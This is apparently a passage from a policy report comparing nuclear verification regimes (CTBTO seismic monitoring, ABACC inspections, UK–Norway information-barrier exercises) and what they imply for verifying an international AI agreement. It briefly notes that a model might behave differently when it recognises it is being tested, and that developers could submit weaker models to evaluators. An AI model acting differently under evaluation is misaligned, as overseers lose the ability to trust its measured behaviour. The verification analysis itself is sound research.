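The stations send their recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software combines the signals into probable events, and analysts correct the results. The centre gives governments the raw recordings and its own analysis. It reports where and when each event happened and how strong it was, but governments decide whether anyone broke the treaty. A national data centre can accept the international centre's analysis, redo it, or add recordings from its own stations and other networks.

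The data are open to governments that have signed the treaty but not to the public. Researchers need a contract to use selected recordings, and only 28 such contracts were active at the end of 2025. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025) reports about 2,000 authorised users in 153 countries, but 34 signatories had no access. Some of the 153 make little use of the data, so fewer than 153 can reach their own judgment.

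The CTBTO has long tried to raise that number. It has trained more than 12,700 station operators and national data centre staff since 1999. It also gives countries NDC in a Box, a software package that includes the program its own analysts use to analyse radioactive samples. In 2025 it installed computer equipment in ten countries, including Yemen, Eswatini and Solomon Islands. A campaign that began in 2022 has helped 17 countries set up a national data centre or revive an old one.

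Training in local languages and regions probably helps too. In June 2026, 25 people from nine countries attended a course in Turkmenistan for Russian-speaking data centres, according to the Embassy of Turkmenistan in Austria (2026). National centres can also practise together. In a 2026 exercise, they analysed the same event using the shared data and any other data their countries had collected.

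The tools still come from a few countries. The United States donated the software that Vienna is using as the basis for its new seismic system, France helps develop the infrasound software, and Norway supplied another monitoring program. Experts from 25 national centres have been testing the American analysis program, which gives them a chance to find faults before everyone depends on it.

### North Korea's 2017 test

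The CTBTO used recordings from 189 stations to calculate a magnitude of 6.07 for North Korea's nuclear test on 3 September 2017. It placed the explosion within an area of 109 square kilometres. For the much smaller test in 2006, when it had detections from only 22 stations, the area was 880 square kilometres.

National agencies calculated the event's magnitude and location themselves. The US Geological Survey and China's earthquake agency both reported a magnitude of 6.3, Japan's weather agency 6.1 and South Korea's 5.7. All four located the event at or near North Korea's known test site. American and Chinese seismologists could agree that a large explosion had taken place there without having to trust each other.

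The teams would have had more trouble agreeing on a yield. If magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, the gap between magnitudes 5.7 and 6.3 represents a sixfold difference in yield, though part of that gap arises because agencies calculate magnitude differently. Published yield estimates varied by about that much, from roughly 50 kilotons in South Korea's estimate to about 250 in that of the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR. This would be a serious problem for a treaty with a 150-kiloton limit, but a complete ban only requires the teams to agree that there was a nuclear explosion.

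North Korea also announced the test, so the seismologists never had to persuade a government that denied it. A smaller explosion would be harder to identify if the country responsible called it an earthquake or a mining accident. Radioactive gas might settle the question if any escaped and reached a monitoring station.

### Would open data work for AI?

Seismology is good evidence that open data makes the checkers' nationality matter less. A Chinese analyst who suspects an American one of bias can redo the analysis from the same recordings. Even in seismology, though, raw recordings are not much more useful than a foreign expert's word to a country with no trained seismologists to analyse them.

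A more basic difficulty for an AI agreement is that much less of the evidence would leave the site. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power lines, but the calculations inside send out no signal that a station in Norway could identify. The host has to let somebody collect the evidence, and some of it, such as a model's internal numbers and the test questions, has to stay secret.

A model's behaviour is also harder to measure than ground motion. Seismologists disagree about yield because rock differs from place to place, but they can correct for that with explosions of known size. An evaluator's result can change with the wording of a request, the tools a model has and, as AISI's hacking tests showed, the amount of computing it may use. A model might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

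Some AI evidence is closer to a seismic recording, which other countries can analyse for themselves. If an agreement required data centres to report chip counts, electricity use and running time, the verification body could give every party the raw figures as well as its conclusion. A Kenyan engineer could then recalculate the size of a Chinese or American training run. She would still need assurance that the meters had not been tampered with, and the host might object that the figures revealed too much about its industry.

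Evaluators could also practise together before any treaty exists, as the Group of Scientific Experts did. Its members practised on earthquakes, which belonged to no country, and evaluators could use models that anyone can download. American, Chinese, Indian and Kenyan teams could test the same model, publish every prompt and answer that was safe to share, and work out why their results differed. The government institutes' joint tests were a start, but they did not include China or India, whereas the seismologists' group included both superpowers. The proposed joint US–China research on verification could fill part of that gap.

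Seismologists had 18 years to practise before negotiations began, and AI evaluators are unlikely to get that long. Evaluators would also be practising on downloadable models, which are the easier cases. They would still need a developer's permission to test a secret model, whereas seismologists who had trained on earthquakes could record a nuclear test without the consent of the country responsible.

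## Argentina–Brazil inspections and the UK–Norway warhead exercises

Seismologists can study a nuclear test from another continent, but checking a fuel plant or the dismantling of a warhead requires going inside or trusting someone who has. Two arrangements for such inspections did not need a large corps of neutral experts. Argentina and Brazil have sent their own nuclear specialists into each other's plants since 1992. In 2007 Britain and Norway began work on the harder problem of how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could check another country's warheads without learning how to build one.

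### From rivalry to mutual inspection

In the early 1980s Argentina and Brazil both had military governments and secret programmes to enrich uranium. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and each had reason to fear that the other wanted a bomb.

Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. The new presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy, and in 1987 and 1988 they visited each other's enrichment sites. Brazil's military continued some of its nuclear work until 1990, when Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft that the military had apparently dug for a nuclear test.

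Officials from Argentina and Brazil met five or six times that year to write common rules for nuclear accounting. A participant recalls in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* that they first planned for each country's nuclear energy commission to inspect the other country. Nobody had mentioned a new organisation, but in July 1991 the two governments created one, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). One advantage of a joint agency was that if one country accused the other, the records and instruments would not belong to the accuser.

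### How the inspections work

Each government nominates inspectors from its own nuclear industry, and ABACC's commission, which has two members from each country, appoints them. The inspectors keep their ordinary jobs, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions to inspect sites in the other country.

Before a mission, the inspectors collect instruments and metal seals from ABACC. At the site they audit records, count and weigh material, and take samples, always with the plant's operator present. They then write a report that includes their judgment of any discrepancies. The report has to be very detailed because the inspectors return to other jobs and somebody else may have to follow up, according to Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues (2024) in *Three Decades of ABACC*. ABACC's permanent technical staff check the report. If they can't resolve a discrepancy, the commission informs the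 country concerned, and a country that has broken the agreement must correct the breach.

The table gives figures from ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

| 2024 | In Argentina | In Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 |
| Enrichment plants | 2 | 3 |
| Power reactors, including any under construction | 5 | 3 |
| Inspections and design checks | 91 | 82 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
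| Days of inspection | 156 | 387 |
| Inspectors used | 27 of 53 Brazilians | 28 of 47 Argentines |

Argentine inspectors spent about 14 days each on inspections in Brazil, while Brazilian inspectors spent about six each in Argentina. Part of the difference came from the Angra 2 reactor, where Brazil was moving spent fuel into dry storage and inspectors had to be present almost continuously from April to September. ABACC bases how often it inspects a plant on the plant's type, its material and how quickly someone could turn that material into a weapon, so the two countries don't have to receive the same number of visits. American and Chinese negotiators could use the same principle if they disagreed about how many inspections each side should receive.

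The 55 inspectors worked about 1,200 days for ABACC, or 22 each, including travel, preparation and reports. Five or six full-time employees could have done that much work, but ABACC would then have had far fewer specialists to choose from, and the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear industries would have lost those people entirely. In 2025 ABACC had 98 inspectors and carried out 119 inspections.

ABACC's training is also short. The general course that ten new Argentine inspectors took in October 2026 lasted five days, compared with six months for the IAEA's introductory course. ABACC can keep the course this short because its recruits already know how nuclear plants work.

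It would be difficult to copy the Argentina–Brazil inspections for AI. The people who best understand a large AI data centre work for companies that compete with its owner. A Google engineer who spent 22 days a year inside Alibaba's data centres would learn things Google wanted to know. An AI agreement could use engineers from universities, government laboratories or electricity companies instead, but fewer of them would have run a large AI cluster.

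### How the IAEA reaches its own conclusion

A third country might worry that Argentina and Brazil would cover for each other. If the two disagreed, ABACC's commission, which is split evenly between them, might not be able to settle the dispute. Both problems are reasons to involve an outsider. Since March 1994, the IAEA has also applied safeguards in the two countries under an agreement with them and ABACC.

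Gonzalez and colleagues explain that the IAEA must be able to verify ABACC's findings, partly through its own measurements and observations. The two agencies inspect together where they can, but each reaches its own conclusion. They also share equipment, and ABACC owns 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in Argentina and Brazil. Sharing cameras saves money, but a faulty or doctored camera could mislead both agencies.

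ABACC has contributed new methods as well as inspectors. Enrichment plants process uranium hexafluoride, which is corrosive and awkward to transport as a sample. The ABACC-Cristallini method captures it on alumina pellets. Laboratories at the IAEA and in Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Belgium and France tested the method, and inspectors first used it at an enrichment plant in 2024. Argentina and Brazil, which are outside the usual group of equipment suppliers, had developed a technique that inspectors elsewhere could use.

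### The dispute over Brazil's centrifuges

In 2004 Brazil and the IAEA disagreed about a new enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Brazil had put panels around the centrifuges and would not let the agency's inspectors see behind them. Brazil said it was protecting a design its navy had spent years developing. Some foreign analysts suspected that the panels also hid how much of the technology had come from abroad.

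The two sides reached a compromise late that year. Inspectors could examine the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, but the machines stayed largely hidden. The IAEA later made its discovery at Fordow in Iran by examining similar connections. Inspectors in Brazil could also measure the uranium entering and leaving the plant, so they could check what it was producing without learning how to build a Brazilian centrifuge. ABACC now runs a workshop that trains its own and the IAEA's inspectors in the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, according to ABACC's *Our Work*.

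Brazil was worried about what a knowledgeable visitor could learn by looking, so more inspectors, or inspectors from more countries, would not have ended this dispute. The compromise worked because the IAEA could get most of the evidence it needed from other parts of the plant.

### Why Norwegian inspectors could not look inside a warhead

Inspecting a nuclear warhead is a more extreme case, because looking inside one could break international law. Under the NPT, Britain must not help a country without nuclear weapons to make them, and Norway must not seek or receive such help. These rules would apply even if the British completely trusted a Norwegian inspector.

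If Britain promised to dismantle a warhead and Norway saw only a closed box enter a building and scrap metal come out, Norway would not know whether the box had held a warhead. In 2007 researchers from four Norwegian laboratories began to study this problem with Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes the country's warheads. VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in verification, observed the work.

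The UK–Norway exercises concentrated on managed access and information barriers. Managed access means letting foreigners into a secret building without revealing what they must not know. An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and shows inspectors only an agreed result.

### Two countries swap roles

In the first exercises, Norway and Britain swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state that had ten "Odin" bombs left and had invited "Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons played by the British, to watch it dismantle one. The swap reduced the risk of leaking real secrets, since the Norwegian hosts knew none, and let each country see the problem from the other's position.

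The British inspectors visited the mock weapons laboratory in Norway in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 for the dismantlement, which took several days. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe what they did:

1. They checked the empty dismantlement area for hidden radioactive material and sealed possible exits.
2. They used the information barrier to test the closed container that supposedly held the bomb.
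3. After each stage of dismantlement, they tested the container that supposedly held the bomb's nuclear core and checked that every other container leaving the area was free of radioactive material.
4. They sealed the core's container and followed it to a monitored store.

The inspectors marked each seal with glue containing glitter, which settled in a random pattern that the hosts would have found very hard to copy. The inspectors photographed the pattern and later switched quickly between old and new pictures on a screen to spot any change.

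The hosts searched the inspectors with a metal detector, supplied their notepads and read their notes. Host staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. This required many people, and at times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

Both teams reported high confidence in the result, although they had found obvious weaknesses. Some seals peeled off painted walls, vehicles were almost impossible to seal, and covers that hid secret tools could also have hidden radioactive material.

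A bigger gap, which the researchers call the initialisation problem, was that the inspectors could not prove that the object they tracked had come from an Odin bomb. They could show only that the same radioactive object had passed through every stage. If Torland had put a suitable radioactive source in a fake bomb on the first day, the inspectors would have followed the fake to the store. Torland let some of them see the bomb's casing and gave them documents about its history, but a host willing to make a fake bomb could also forge the documents.

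### When Norway inspected Britain

In the December 2010 exercise, the two countries played roles that matched their real status, with Britain as the nuclear-armed host and Norway as the non-nuclear inspector. The Norwegians inspected a building at the Atomic Weapons Establishment that Britain did not use for dismantling warheads. The British hosts had instructions to put security first and not to volunteer help.

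This exercise went much less smoothly, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015). The hosts would not provide building plans or explain how the warhead container was made. The Norwegians could not identify how material might be smuggled out of the building, or judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work on the container. They left with an incomplete understanding of the building and its role in the dismantlement process.

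The British inspectors' high confidence in 2009 had therefore depended partly on a cooperative host. Norwegian participants still found the 2010 exercise valuable. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, reports that it convinced them the security restrictions the British had described were genuine.

### How the information barrier worked

The two countries designed the barrier together, and each built a prototype. A germanium detector measured the energies of the gamma rays coming from a closed container. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so software could determine whether the declared material was inside. The barrier then showed a green light if it was or a red light if it wasn't, and deleted the measurements.

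The 2009 exercise used cobalt-60, a stand-in that revealed no weapons secrets. The researchers later adapted the box to plutonium, which is more suitable for weapons if it contains a lot of plutonium-239 and little plutonium-240. The new version showed green only if the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold.

Suppose the threshold was 10 to 1. Plutonium with 94 parts of the first isotope to 6 of the second has a ratio of about 16 to 1, so the light would be green. A mixture of 80 parts to 20 has a ratio of 4 to 1, so the light would be red. A ratio of 12 to 1 would also turn the light green, so the inspectors would not learn the exact ratio.

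The threshold has to stay fixed because each answer reveals a little about the ratio. If inspectors knew that the ratio was between 10 and 26 and could choose a new threshold for each test, they could try 18 first and then keep halving the remaining range. After four tests they would know the ratio to within 1.

Researchers tested the barrier on several hundred grams of plutonium at a time at Dounreay, Scotland, in 2012. They improved its accuracy and tried it on standard samples in 2014. Even a perfectly accurate barrier would not solve the initialisation problem, because a box could contain the right kind of plutonium without that plutonium being part of a warhead.

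### Could both sides trust the box?

The hosts fear that such a box might secretly record what it measures, and the inspectors fear that somebody has rigged it to show green every time, so each side has reason to distrust a box supplied by the other.

Norway and Britain tried to address both fears by keeping the box simple. They built it from standard commercial parts, in separate modules that were easy to inspect. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the hosts to replace any module, then take the original away and examine it. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

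Random choice makes this more effective. If the hosts supplied ten copies of the processing module, the inspectors could choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the hosts had rigged one copy, there would be a 90 per cent chance that the inspectors took it apart. If they had rigged two or more, the inspectors would always take apart at least one of them. But the method works only if the inspectors can recognise a rigged module.

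Software is harder to check than a circuit board with a few parts. The researchers wrote the barrier's program twice, once in the high-level language Ada and once in assembly code, which is much closer to the instructions the processor follows. They wanted to see which version was easier for both sides to verify. Ada is easier to read, but another program, a compiler, has to translate it into those instructions, and somebody might have tampered with the compiler.

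Norway and Britain did not test any of this against attempts to cheat in 2009, when they assumed that the equipment had passed its security checks. The barrier showed green all four times the inspectors used it, but nobody had tried to rig it. In 2015 the two countries still described the barrier as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection. They finished the project in 2016 and published the designs, software and test data, so engineers in any country can look for faults that the two teams missed.

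### How much did Norway contribute?

Norway and the United Kingdom reported that the Norwegians had challenged long-held British opinions. That is a plausible benefit of working with outsiders, though both governments had an interest in presenting the project as a success. Plant is more sceptical, arguing that for the first few years the two countries improved their understanding of each other more than they advanced the technology. Britain was doing far more technical work with the United States, with much less publicity. In 2011 Britain and the United States rehearsed a dismantlement at a working British nuclear weapons site, using real nuclear material in a mock warhead.

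The UK's partnership with the United States could go further than its work with Norway because the UK and the United States are allowed to share nuclear secrets. Norway's part is still necessary, since a third country has little reason to believe two nuclear-armed allies who certify each other's disarmament. Shared expertise also did not guarantee a smooth inspection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* says that the US–UK exercise showed how easily the participants' confidence could be disrupted.

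The UK–Norway project also spread some of the necessary knowledge. Twelve countries without nuclear weapons attended a workshop in London in 2011. Students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States later took part in six inspection exercises, which King's College London used to study trust.

### The exercise with Sweden and the United States

Sweden and the United States joined Britain and Norway in October 2017 for an exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, an English air base that used to store nuclear weapons. After two years of preparation, the participants spent two weeks practising tracking warheads from the time the armed forces withdraw them from service until they reach the dismantlement site. According to the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), they also practised checks on warheads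 that would stay in service.

All four countries took part in the planning. Smartt, in *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS*, lists separate groups for management, procedures, simulation, technology and training, with members from each country. The organisers concluded that countries with and without nuclear weapons could both contribute to verification (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019, *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation*). Plant points out that by 2019 the four governments had not published a detailed report like those from the earlier exercises, so outsiders could not easily judge this conclusion. The four countries were also on friendly terms, so LETTERPRESS is poor evidence of how inspectors would cope with a host who wanted to deceive them.

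### What each arrangement needed

| | Argentina and Brazil | Britain and Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Stage reached | Regular inspections since 1992 | Exercises and a research prototype |
| Visitors' expertise | Similar to the hosts' | Enough to help design and examine the equipment |
| What visitors could see | Records, nuclear material and most of the plant | Closed containers, a few documents and a red or green light |
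| What outsiders can check | The IAEA makes its own measurements | The barrier's published designs and test data |

ABACC works because Argentina and Brazil each have people who run the same kinds of nuclear plant. An Argentine who has worked at an enrichment plant knows what to ask at a Brazilian one. If Argentina had no such plants, it would have to rely on Brazilian explanations or foreign advice.

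ABACC also needed two governments that wanted to open their programmes. One person interviewed by IPS said the system "works well, because relations between the two countries are very good", and another said the inspections themselves build trust. Both are probably right, but the presidents' visits came several years before the first inspection, so better relations came first. The United States and China might have enough experts to copy ABACC but still lack the political conditions for it.

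The UK–Norway method can work with a larger gap in expertise between the two sides than the Argentina–Brazil inspections. Norway had never built a warhead, but it had research reactors, radiation specialists and engineers who could understand every part of the information barrier. Under an AI agreement, Brazil or Kenya could similarly help design a sealed computer that ran an agreed test on a secret American model and showed a green light if the score was below a limit. The country's engineers would have to know enough about hardware and software to notice a rigged computer, but they would not have to see the model or be able to build one like it.

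Such a computer would have its own initialisation problem, because a company could submit a weaker model than the one it uses. This would be easier to check for AI than for warheads, since inspectors could compare short strings calculated from the model files to confirm that the company was running the model it had submitted, as in the proposed checks on data centres. A match would not rule out a second, undeclared model.

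The computer would also be much more complicated than the UK–Norway barrier, which used ordinary electronic parts to check one thing about plutonium. The two friendly countries worked on the barrier for nine years and still did not consider it ready for a real inspection.
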